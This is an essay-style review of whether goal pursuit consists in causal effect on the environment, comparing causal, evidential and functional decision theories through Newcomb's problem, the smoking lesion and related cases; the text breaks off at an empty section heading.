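# Goal pursuit as causal effect on the environment, and the rival accounts

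## The claim and the terms needed to dispute it

The causal account of goal pursuit holds that "pursuing goals is about having a particular causal effect on the environment", as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) puts it. The paper proposes a numerical score for goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is pursuit of some outcome, and makes this claim to justify building the score out of causes and effects. Philosophers, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all discuss goal-directedness, in people, rats, cells and AI systems, but they have no agreed account of what it is.

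In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues call their claim "a common but not universal view in philosophy" and cite Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entry is only loosely relevant. It is about which choices are rational, and whether a rational chooser should care only about what an act brings about or also about what it indicates. Their claim is about what it takes to pursue a goal at all, rationally or not. Someone who buys lottery tickets to get out of debt is probably pursuing solvency badly, but they are still pursuing it. So even if causal decision theory is correct, their claim is still open to dispute.

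### A mouse, some cheese and a banana

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their score with an example that can also introduce most of the terms. A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and gets the cheese or doesn't.

A variable is anything in the situation that can take more than one value. There are three here: S, the side the cheese is on; D, the direction the mouse moves; and T, whether the mouse gets the cheese. A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which each arrow stands for a direct causal influence. An arrow runs from S to D because the position of the cheese affects the mouse's move. Arrows run from both S and D to T because together they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables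 the graph includes. If we add a variable for the square the mouse ends up on, the arrow from D to T becomes a chain of two arrows.

A decision rule, or policy, maps what a system observes to what it does. It can involve chance, as when a mouse's policy sends it towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2.

Suppose an observer can see this mouse but not the cheese. Conditioning means updating probabilities after learning a variable's value, without setting it. An observer who sees the mouse go left should raise the probability that the cheese is on the left from 0.5 to 0.8. An intervention, written do(D = left), sets the variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains this as erasing the arrows that point into D in the graph. If the observer puts the mouse on the left,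 the probability that the cheese is there stays at 0.5, because the cheese's location did not affect where the mouse went. The mouse's chance of a meal is likewise 0.8 after the observer sees it go left and 0.5 after the observer puts it there. Randomised drug trials aim at intervention in this sense, because a coin flip, rather than the patient's education or insurance, determines who takes the drug.

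A utility function states a candidate goal by ranking outcomes numerically. For the mouse, MacDermott and colleagues use +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Values of 10 and 0 would work as well, because changing a utility function's zero and unit doesn't change the preferences it expresses, a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern that Abel and Ho (2026) cite in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, each weighted by its probability. For this mouse it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always got the cheese would have an expected utility of 1, and one that moved at random would have 0.

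The weights in such an average are the probabilities of outcomes *if* the system acts in a certain way, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret that "if". In Weirich's example, a student doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. His reasoning can be corrected by conditioning on studying or by treating studying as an intervention, and in his case both corrections lead to the same choice.

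Conditioning and intervening can also lead to opposite decisions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five but can't tell when. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. Eating the banana doesn't cause the migraine. Conditional on her eating one, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65, compared with 0.12 if she abstains. Under an intervention, it is 0.26 either way. Suppose the banana is worth 1 and the migraine −20. Conditioning gives an expected value of about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so she should abstain. Intervening gives −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so she should eat the banana.

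Most people side with the second answer, but the two answers may not conflict. If Cheryl knows that the deficiency doesn't influence her choice, her own graph has no arrow from deficiency to banana, and conditioning also gives 0.26.

### Two questions inside one sentence

The sentence from MacDermott and colleagues conflates two questions: how an act must be related to an outcome to serve it, and what makes that outcome the system's goal.

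Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, framed the first question as whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether it is enough that the act goes together with something desirable. The second option is the evidential account, on which an act can serve a goal by being evidence that the goal obtains, whether or not the act causes it. Horwich favoured this account, arguing that the causal approach is more complicated, allows for situations in which every possible act is irrational, has an arbitrary bias about time, and separates what one ought to do from what one ought to hope for. The last objection will not persuade everyone, since Cheryl can sensibly hope to find that she has skipped the banana and still see no reason to skip it.

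Horwich also held that familiar decisions cannot settle the matter, because in normal circumstances the two theories recommend the same acts. This point is more important for the empirical study of goal pursuit, since watching a creature in its usual surroundings will rarely reveal which theory describes it. Once the mouse has seen where the cheese is, for example, its own move gives no further evidence about the cheese, so it will walk to the same square whether it chooses acts by what they cause or by what they indicate.

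An act can also serve an outcome through the rule that produces it. Imagine an experimenter who stocks the maze only for mice whose rule is to leave half the cheese uneaten. By the time such a mouse arrives, the cheese is already there, so leaving half of it only means eating less. Yet mice with that rule eat better than mice without it. On the rule-based account, what serves the goal is the decision rule one follows, wherever that rule is run or predicted. Causal decision theorists can reply that it is rational to cultivate the disposition but that the act it leads to is irrational. Weirich gives this reply in discussing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor rewards people it expects to pass up a sure gain.

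Finally, an act can be part of the outcome. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone who means to respect another person's privacy and so knocks before entering their room. On that occasion, knocking and waiting constitutes respecting their privacy, rather than causing respect as a later effect. Playing the piano for its own sake is similar. Making an omelet is too, on one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, since buying the milk, melting the butter and breaking the eggs are phases of a single activity. If "a causal effect on the environment" means something separate from the behaviour and downstream of it, the quoted claim leaves these cases out. A related difficulty arises in decision theory. Weirich reports Brian Hedden's argument that causal decision theory favours options that would have good outcomes if carried out, which is not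 quite the same as favouring good effects.

The second question arises because every act has many effects. A mouse that walks left gets the cheese, but it also warms the air and leaves droppings on the floor, and nobody thinks those were its goals. The word "particular" in the quoted sentence must refer to the effect that is the goal, but we can't identify that effect by causation alone.

Some biologists identify goals by the pattern of behaviour. *Mind Everywhere* lists several marks of goal-directedness, including persistence in the face of difficulties, success from different starting points, and having several ways to reach the same end, as a body can cool itself by sweating, panting or sitting in the shade. Abel and Ho take the usual view in cognitive science, that a goal is an inner state. They describe it as a representation that combines with knowledge of the world and steers behaviour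 towards whatever is likely to achieve the goal. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, contrast two other answers. The historical one says that evolution selected a trait for one of its effects, and that this effect sets the standard for success or error. They prefer the organisational answer, which bases the standard on how a living system keeps itself going. *What does it mean to be an agent?* gives a version of the organisational answer, in which goals are stable end states that a system maintains by compensating for disturbances. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that attributing goals is legitimate so far as it helps an observer predict behaviour, and MacDermott and colleagues build on his view.

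Answering one question does not settle the other. MacDermott and colleagues give a causal answer to the first and adopt Dennett's answer to the second. Someone else might hold that goals are inner representations and that a creature with such a goal can pursue it by choosing actions that are evidence it will be achieved. An objection to either answer may therefore not apply to the other.

### Effects of behaviour and causes of behaviour

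The word "causal" can also mislead, because the causal account is separate from the causal theory of action. The causal account concerns the effects of behaviour on the world, which the arrow leaving D represents in the mouse's graph. The causal theory of action concerns where behaviour comes from, which in this example is what happens inside the mouse just before D. It holds that behaviour is intentional action when inner states such as desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats this theory as the standard one.

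The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action illustrates the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument for the theory with Larry, a man who goes to the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and believe that the barber sells it. If he went for the haircut and not for the soda, something must make that true. Davidson's answer is that only the desire for a haircut and the belief that he could get one there caused him to go. Philosophers such as George Wilson and Scott Sehon reject this. They hold that explaining an action by its purpose is a distinct form of explanation that doesn't require inner causes. They can still accept that pursuing a goal is a matter of having effects.

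Cheryl's case is the opposite. Suppose she leaves the banana because she wants a day without a migraine and believes that eating bananas is a sign of one coming. Her desire causes her to abstain, so the causal theory of action counts her as abstaining for the sake of a day without a migraine, provided that a belief about a sign can fill the role Davidson gave to a belief about a means. But abstaining has no effect on whether she gets a migraine, so on the causal account it does nothing for that goal.

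Psychologists' definitions tend to mix the two senses. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* counts an action as goal-directed only if the agent shows knowledge of what its actions cause and selects its behaviour using inner representations of the outcomes it desires. The first requirement resembles the causal account, but it concerns the agent's knowledge of an effect, whereas MacDermott and colleagues ask whether the behaviour can have the effect.

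### Why it matters for measurement

The dispute between these accounts is not just about words, because they call for different evidence. On the causal account, investigators have to find out what the system's behaviour can change. MacDermott and colleagues therefore need to be able to try different decision rules in the environment, since records of past behaviour are not enough to calculate their score. Testing for evidential or rule-based pursuit requires unusual situations in which act and outcome go together although the act has no influence on the outcome. If goals are inner representations, a standard test is to change the outcome and see whether behaviour changes too. Abel and Ho mention experiments in which researchers move the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old spot seems to have had a goal, while one that keeps running there seems to have had a habit. On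 a historical account, the relevant evidence is the system's ancestry, and on an organisational account it is what the system restores after a disturbance.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues argue in *Mistakes in action* (2025) that markers for goals, rather than the goals themselves, start and stop goal-directed actions. An animal might eat to nourish its tissues but stop at some sign of nourishment. If an experimenter separated the sign from the nourishment, the animal would follow the sign, but that alone would not show that the sign was its goal.

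The accounts can also disagree about a single animal, such as a mouse searching a maze after the cheese has been removed. The score proposed by MacDermott and colleagues is zero here, because nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese. A psychologist who looks for an inner representation could find that the mouse still wants cheese as much as before. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use the same empty maze to argue against definitions based on behaviour. With no cheese to find, all strategies are equally good, and aimless wandering looks just like a search.

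Rajcic and Søgaard also object to attempts to infer goals from a system's internals, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They argue partly that Dennett's approach allows several equally valid interpretations of one system, provided each predicts well. This is a good reason for doubt if interpretation makes an outcome a goal, but a much weaker one if natural selection or an inner representation does. Every account, however, faces their question of how specifically to describe a goal, such as whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

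Four kinds of evidence bear on these disputes. Philosophers use thought experiments that separate causes, signs and rules. Formal results show what a given definition of goal-directedness implies, which sometimes surprises its supporters. Experiments on animals and people break the link between an act and its usual outcome. The most recent work tests AI systems, whose behaviour researchers can sample at will and whose internal states they can examine directly.

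## Thought experiments in decision theory: causes, evidence and rules

Philosophers usually contrast the causal and evidential accounts using Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and she wants as much money as she can get.

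Let D be her decision and U the money she leaves with. On evidential decision theory, a rational chooser picks the decision d with the highest E[U | D = d], her average payoff given that decision. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, and her average is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If she takes both, the opaque box is probably empty, and her average is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So on this theory she should take one box.

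Under causal decision theory, she should pick the decision with the highest E[U | do(D = d)]. Intervening on her decision removes its dependence on whatever the predictor saw in her, so the probability that the opaque box is full stays at her prior estimate, p. Taking one box then has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for any value of p.

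The conflict arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that with these sums conditioning favours one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Nozick offered a simple argument for taking both boxes. Suppose the chooser has a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whether the friend sees a million or nothing, she will advise taking both. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the chooser can follow this advice without hearing it, or even without having the friend. An evidential chooser, however, would pay $100,000 to stop the predictor from telling her what is in the box. Once she knew the contents, her choice would no longer be evidence about them, so she would take both boxes, and people who take both average $11,000. It seems odd to pay to avoid learning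 something so relevant, though people who pay do tend to leave richer.

### News value, efficacy and control

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each act. Paul Weirich explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they distinguished an act's news value, which uses conditional probabilities, from its efficacy in attaining goals, which uses the probabilities of conditionals about what would happen if the act were performed. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has a high news value because it would be good to learn that one was about to do it, but taking both boxes has greater efficacy.

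These conditionals can be read in more than one way. Suppose someone takes both boxes from a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, notes that many people can hear "she would have won the million had she taken one box" as true, because the predictor would have foreseen that choice. They can also hear "she would have won nothing" as true, because the box was empty. Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which holds everything fixed except the choice and whatever it influences. Weirich gives a good reason for deliberating this way: someone at the edge of a cliff shouldn't reason that if she jumped, she would be wearing a parachute.

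David Lewis put the causal information into the possible states of the world instead. He called these states dependency hypotheses. Each is a maximally specific proposition about how the things the chooser cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. A student deciding whether to study might consider three simplified versions: he would pass only if he studied, he would pass either way, or he would fail either way. He works out how good studying would be under each hypothesis, weights each result by how probable he thinks the hypothesis is, and adds them up. The expected utility of an act A is the sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × U(K and A). Because the weights are P(K) rather than P(K | A), an act gets no credit for being a sign that a favourable hypothesis is true. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is either full whatever the chooser does or empty whatever she does, and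 taking both boxes is better under each hypothesis.

Hedden (2023) argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* that formulas like these are not really about causing things. He would replace causal decision theory with a counterfactual theory that ranks acts by the outcomes that would probably obtain if one performed them. In one of his cases, someone wants a window broken and sees that another person has just thrown a rock at it. If she throws too, her rock will knock the other one aside and break the window, and the effort will tire her a little. If she doesn't, the window will break anyway. Her throw would cause the breakage, but she has no reason to throw. Hedden also mentions acts that constitute a good outcome without causing it, like the respectful knock on the door.

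Gallow replies that causal decision theory has always been counterfactual, and that "causal" in its name refers to influence. One event can cause another even when the chooser has no influence over whether the second happens. In the window example, whether she throws doesn't affect whether the window breaks. Christopher Hitchcock gave the same reading in 2013. Gallow admits that the theory's founders sometimes wrote loosely, as when Lewis spoke of acts that tend to "cause good results".

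Gallow is probably right about the history. The distinction also shows that the claim this report began with, that pursuing goals is about "having a particular causal effect", is ambiguous. The pointless throw is a good way to pursue the goal of a broken window if the phrase means causing the outcome, but it does nothing for that goal if the phrase means influencing whether the outcome happens. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* must mean influence, since its score compares what would happen under different decision rules.

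### A harmless habit and a fatal disease

Newcomb's problem is far-fetched, so many philosophers prefer to test the evidential account on cases of illness. In the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers get cancer more often, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the decision of someone who believes this. She values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10. She thinks the probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't, but only because smoking would indicate that she has the gene.

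Conditioning on each act gives an expected value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 for smoking and 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for abstaining. So an evidential chooser quits, although she is sure that quitting will not protect her. A causal chooser goes on smoking, because smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene. The companies meant the story to keep people smoking, so they evidently expected their customers to reason causally.

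Cheryl's banana has the same structure, and there the evidential answer also seemed wrong to most people. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey defended the evidential theory by denying that it gives this answer in realistic cases. The gene makes people smoke by making them want to. Once the smoker notices her craving, she already has evidence that she probably has the gene, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it, so P(cancer | craving and smoking) = P(cancer | craving). If that probability is 0.8, smoking has an expected value of −7 and abstaining −8, so conditioning now favours smoking too. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because it assumes that the common cause produces a feeling, or "tickle", that the person can notice.

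Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. The chooser's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction. If she knows her beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice, so even an evidential chooser takes both boxes.

Weirich collects several replies. Lewis and John Pollock object that a theory of rational choice should also give the right advice to people who don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose according to them. Paul Horwich objects that someone might know her beliefs and desires but not how they produce her choice, so the choice can still surprise her. Eells answered with a version in which the chooser updates her probabilities as she deliberates, but Howard Sobel argues that this doesn't remove every disagreement between the theories, and that where evidential theory does reach the right answer, it does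 so for the wrong reasons. Simon Huttegger, who develops the defence further, accepts that it can fail when the predictor knows more than the agent about how the agent decides.

The defence therefore works better in cases involving cravings than in those involving predictors. Neal requires that in a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the chooser knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change how accurate she thinks the predictor is, given her choice. If she learned the prediction from a tickle, she would be facing a different problem.

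If the tickle defence works for creatures that know their own motives, the evidential and causal accounts will rarely differ about what such creatures do. They could still differ about a creature that has no insight into its motives and so learns something new from its own behaviour. People who can report their cravings are therefore poor subjects in which to look for evidential pursuit.

### Why aren't you rich?

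The most popular argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers leave with more money. Lewis called this argument "Why ain'cha rich?" *Newcomb University* quotes Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, as saying that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn.

Nobody disputes that one-boxers do better on average. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face the 99% predictor. About 990 of the one-boxers and 10 of the two-boxers find a full box. Among people with a full box, though, two-boxers get $1,001,000 each and one-boxers get $1,000,000. Among people with an empty box, two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing. One-boxers have the higher average only because so many more of them face a full box, and causal decision theorists think this makes the comparison unfair. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, people who fly business class are richer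 than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich.

Some causal decision theorists add that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, agree that some problems do. A predictor could enrich only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and this would be no argument for choosing alphabetically. But Newcomb's predictor cares only about which decision people reach, not how they reach it, and anyone can one-box. This seems a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, which assumes its own conclusion that one-boxing is irrational, but it doesn't answer the point about business class.

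Some of Ahmed's other arguments involve a series of choices in which causal decision theorists do badly overall. Weirich answers that these arguments depend on a controversial principle for judging sequences. A person can adopt an option at will, but she can't now adopt a whole sequence of future choices, because she has to make each one when its time comes. On the common view, a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is. A defender of Ahmed can reply that a theory of rational choice should help people avoid foreseeably ending up worse off at the end of every stage. The dispute seems to end there.

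Ahmed's argument from determinism, which uses bets like these, is harder to answer. Suppose someone is certain that the distant past and the laws of nature settle everything she does. She must choose between two bets on the proposition that the distant past determined that she would take bet B. Bet A pays $10 if the proposition is true and costs $1 if it is false. Bet B pays $1 if it is true and costs $10 if it is false. She can't influence the distant past, and A is better by $9 whatever the past was like, so causal reasoning favours A. But if she takes A, the proposition is false and she loses $1, while if she takes B, it is true and she wins $1. Evidential reasoning therefore favours B, which seems the sensible choice here.

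Weirich lists several philosophers who have amended causal decision theory in response, and others who defend it as it stands. Kment, one of those who amend it, concedes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Ahmed's examples support evidential decision theory, that Newcomb cases support causal decision theory, and that neither theory gets all the cases right.

### Acts that are evidence about their own effects

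Andy Egan argued against causal decision theory with another kind of case, in which an act is evidence about how well it will work. In his example, an assassin is deciding whether to pull the trigger, and he knows that people who pull it usually have a brain lesion that ruins their aim.

Suppose a hit is worth 10 to him, a miss −100 and holding fire 0. He thinks there is a 5% chance that he has the lesion, but hardly anyone in his position fires, and 90% of those who fire have the lesion. The simplest causal calculation uses the 5% and gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, so he should fire. But once he is sure he will fire, he should expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89, and firing then looks like a terrible idea because of its likely effects.

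Weirich replies that a causal decision theorist can judge each option on the assumption that one takes it. A choice is self-ratifying if, on that assumption, it is still expected to have the best effects. Firing is not self-ratifying. Holding fire isn't either, because an assassin who knows he will hold fire has little reason to suspect a lesion and so has good reason to shoot. Weirich accepts that causal decision theory has no settled answer when no option is self-ratifying.

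Gibbard and Harper had already described such a case. A man knows that Death will look for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death predicts people's movements well. Whichever city he chooses, he then has reason to prefer the other. He can settle the matter by tossing a coin if Death can't predict the toss, but some unstable problems offer no unpredictable way to choose.

Egan's case shows that a defender of the causal account of goal pursuit can't ignore evidence altogether, because what an act indicates can bear on what it will cause. The evidential account goes further and lets what an act indicates count even when the act causes nothing.

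### Choosing a rule

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people choose separately, and each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, police question two partners in crime. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight. Suppose one of them is 80% confident that her partner will do whatever she does. Her expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 = 4 years conditional on confessing and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years conditional on silence. An evidential chooser therefore stays silent, while a causal chooser confesses because that shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

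Yudkowsky and Soares consider an extreme version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players are exact psychological twins. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins are in separate rooms and neither can influence the other. Twins who follow causal decision theory both defect and get $1,000 each.

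Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, functional decision theory, is the best-known form of the rule-based account. A functional decision theorist treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome, given that the function may be running in more than one place. Both twins are running the same function, so each gets a million if its output is "cooperate" and a thousand if it is "defect". A functional decision theorist therefore cooperates.

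Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good predictor is related to the chooser in the same way, because he has a model of her reasoning. A gene that causes cancer contains no such model. A functional decision theorist therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and goes on smoking in the medical case. An evidential chooser would also take one box, but would give up smoking.

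They support this with an argument that a causal decision theorist should find attractive. Before the predictor examines her, she would accept a binding commitment to take one box, because it would cause him to fill the box, but she would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because it wouldn't affect whether she gets cancer. So the two cases differ even by causal standards, although both involve a common cause and a correlated act.

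If both boxes are transparent, the rule-based and evidential accounts recommend different choices. The predictor now fills the second box only if he predicts that the chooser would take that box alone on seeing it full. If she sees the million, an evidential chooser takes both boxes, because she already knows what is inside and leaving the $1,000 would give her no new evidence about it. A causal chooser also takes both. A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000, because people who follow that rule usually find the million there. With a 99% accurate predictor, people whose rule is to take both average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. People who leave the $1,000 when they see the million, and take it when the second box is empty, average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

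The argument from riches also counts against evidential decision theory. But the functional decision theorist, who can see $1,001,000 and could take all of it, takes $1,000 less. Many people will find that harder to accept than one-boxing in the original problem, where she at least doesn't know what she is giving up.

### Six theories and one missing experiment

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) puts all these theories into one framework. It extends the causal graph with mechanism variables, which determine how other variables depend on their causes. One of these is the chooser's decision rule, R. In Newcomb's problem, R influences both her decision, D, and the prediction, since the predictor learns about her rule. Conditioning on D leaves this connection intact, so the decision is evidence about what is in the box,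 whereas intervening on D breaks the arrow from R to D. A functional decision theorist intervenes on the rule instead, maximising E[U | do(R = r)], which changes both the decision and the prediction.

The classification depends on two differences. The first is whether a chooser evaluates acts in light of what she has observed (updateful) or evaluates whole rules without taking the observation into account (updateless). The second is whether she evaluates her options by conditioning, by intervening on physical causes, or by intervening on a logical variable. Intervening on a logical variable means imagining that her code gives a different result everywhere it runs, including in her twin.

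| Theory | What the chooser does | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on the act | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Intervenes on the act | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | Intervenes on the act, logically | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
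| Updateless causal | Intervenes on the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Intervenes on the rule, logically | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless causal decision theory is the most interesting of the six for the nature of goal pursuit. It involves only ordinary physical causes, but its followers take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem because their rule affects what the predictor puts in the box. So someone who sees a system take one box can't conclude that it treats its acts as evidence. The system might be causally affecting its environment through its rule, which a defender of the causal account could count as pursuing the money. Only in the case of the copy do we have to choose between physical causes and something else, because physically changing one twin's rule doesn't change the other's.

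MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli raise the serious objection that no one can yet describe, even in principle, an experiment that would reveal what follows from an intervention on the logical variable. Running modified code in one machine changes that machine but not the copies. By contrast, an evidential chooser can learn what she needs by watching similar people face the same decision. A causal chooser can use a randomised trial that assigns acts to people, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments, and an updateless causal chooser can use a trial that assigns rules. MacDermott and her co-authors suggest that updateless evidential theory may be an adequate substitute for functional theory, since it needs only observations and the two seem to disagree only about cases like the smoking one.

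The objection is a bigger problem for a measure of goal pursuit than for a theory of rational choice. A philosopher can stipulate in a thought experiment that two programs are identical. An investigator measuring how far a system's rule serves its goals wherever that rule operates would have to find the places where it operates and decide whether a rough imitation counts as the same rule.

A careless description of these cases can also make accurate prediction impossible. If the boxes are transparent and the predictor predicts only whether the chooser will take one box, she can follow the rule of taking one box only when that box is empty, and he will always be wrong. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli avoid this by treating accurate predictions as depending on the chooser's rule and not on her act.

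### How much the details matter

Neal thinks more than fifty years of disagreement about Newcomb's problem come from describing it too abstractly. Ahmed and others have doubted that anyone could face the problem. Neal replies that a predictor with no special powers could beat the 50.05% threshold by sorting people into groups, such as philosophy students or college graduates with high blood pressure, because almost any two groups will differ somewhat in how often they take one box. He argues that it is rational for people who know the predictor works this way to take both boxes.

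Neal argues that a predictor who is nearly always right, by contrast, would have to simulate each person's thoughts. He adds that on a functionalist view of consciousness, where the right pattern of processing is enough for experience, the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. A chooser who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because her choice may determine what goes into it. Neal concludes that causal decision theory gives the right answer in both kinds of case.

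The argument about simulations will persuade only people who accept that view of consciousness. His point about groups doesn't depend on that view, and it creates a difficulty for the rule-based account. A predictor who goes by blood pressure and schooling doesn't compute anything like the chooser's reasoning. He resembles the gene more than the calculator, so a functional decision theorist should presumably take both boxes from him. If so, knowing that a predictor is 60% or even 90% accurate isn't enough for her to decide what to do, because she also needs to know how he makes his predictions.

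Philosophers remain divided between taking one box and taking two. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, the latest edition, 1,071 philosophers answered the question: 31% accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% towards two, and 31% gave another answer. The figures total slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, describe the respondents as English-speaking philosophers from around the world.

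Specialists are much less divided. According to the forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The post says the decision theorists are badly wrong. These specialists may have recognised a tempting mistake, or their training may have taught them to favour the causal answer, and a survey can't show which.

### From how to choose to what pursuit is

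Someone who leaves the $1,000 behind may still be pursuing money, even if the decision theorists are right that leaving it is irrational. Deriving the causal account of goal pursuit from a theory of how one ought to choose requires the further premise that an act is done in pursuit of a goal only if it is a rational way of pursuing that goal, or at least the kind of act that could be.

The premise has some appeal. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes practical rationality as satisfying one's goals in light of one's beliefs. If that is right, a theory of rational choice explains what it takes for an act to serve a goal, and it is easy to conclude that pursuing a goal means doing what serves it.

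But the step is bad, because a foolish attempt, like the debtor's buying lottery tickets, is still an attempt. The causal decision theorist relies on this when he criticizes the one-boxer for pursuing money in a way that costs her $1,000. If she weren't pursuing money, leaving the $1,000 wouldn't be a mistake.

The argument is stronger in the other direction. If one-boxing is a rational way to pursue money, then it is a way to pursue money, even if leaving the $1,000 has no good effect. A successful defence of evidential decision theory would therefore count against the causal account of goal pursuit, except where a one-boxer's rule physically influences the prediction. If causal decision theory were successfully defended instead, that would show only that creatures who act on evidential reasoning pursue their goals badly, and the evidential account could still describe how they pursue them.

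A supporter of the causal account can fall back on the weaker claim that an act *advances* a goal only by influencing whether the goal comes about. Causal decision theory supports this claim. If a gene, rather than smoking, causes an illness, abstaining from cigarettes to avoid that illness doesn't advance anyone's health, however sincerely they abstain for its sake. But the weaker claim is about how much a system's behaviour promotes an outcome, and one could accept it while thinking that goal pursuit itself depends on something else.

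Norms of choice are more likely to matter if goals depend on interpretation, as Dennett holds. An observer who works out what a system wants by treating it as rational has to assume some standard of rational choice, and that assumption can affect the conclusion. Suppose a woman refuses cigarettes that she enjoys and believes to be harmless. An observer who assumes causal reasoning may conclude that she is trying to please her doctor, while one who assumes evidential reasoning may conclude that she is trying to stay healthy. Dennett's test favours whichever standard better predicts her behaviour, but that standard need not be the right way to choose.

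## Cases where trying and having an effect come apart

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a water pipe as well as any plug. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls such a rock "accidentally optimal" for reducing the flow. The rock has a causal effect on its environment, but it isn't trying to stop the water.

Supporters of the causal account can claim that a system pursues an outcome only if its behaviour can influence that outcome, and that pursuit also requires something else. The rock is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that having an effect on an outcome is enough for pursuing it. Cases of effect without pursuit help to show what else pursuit requires. A counterexample to the weaker claim would be a system that pursues an outcome it can't influence.

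### Effects that nobody pursued

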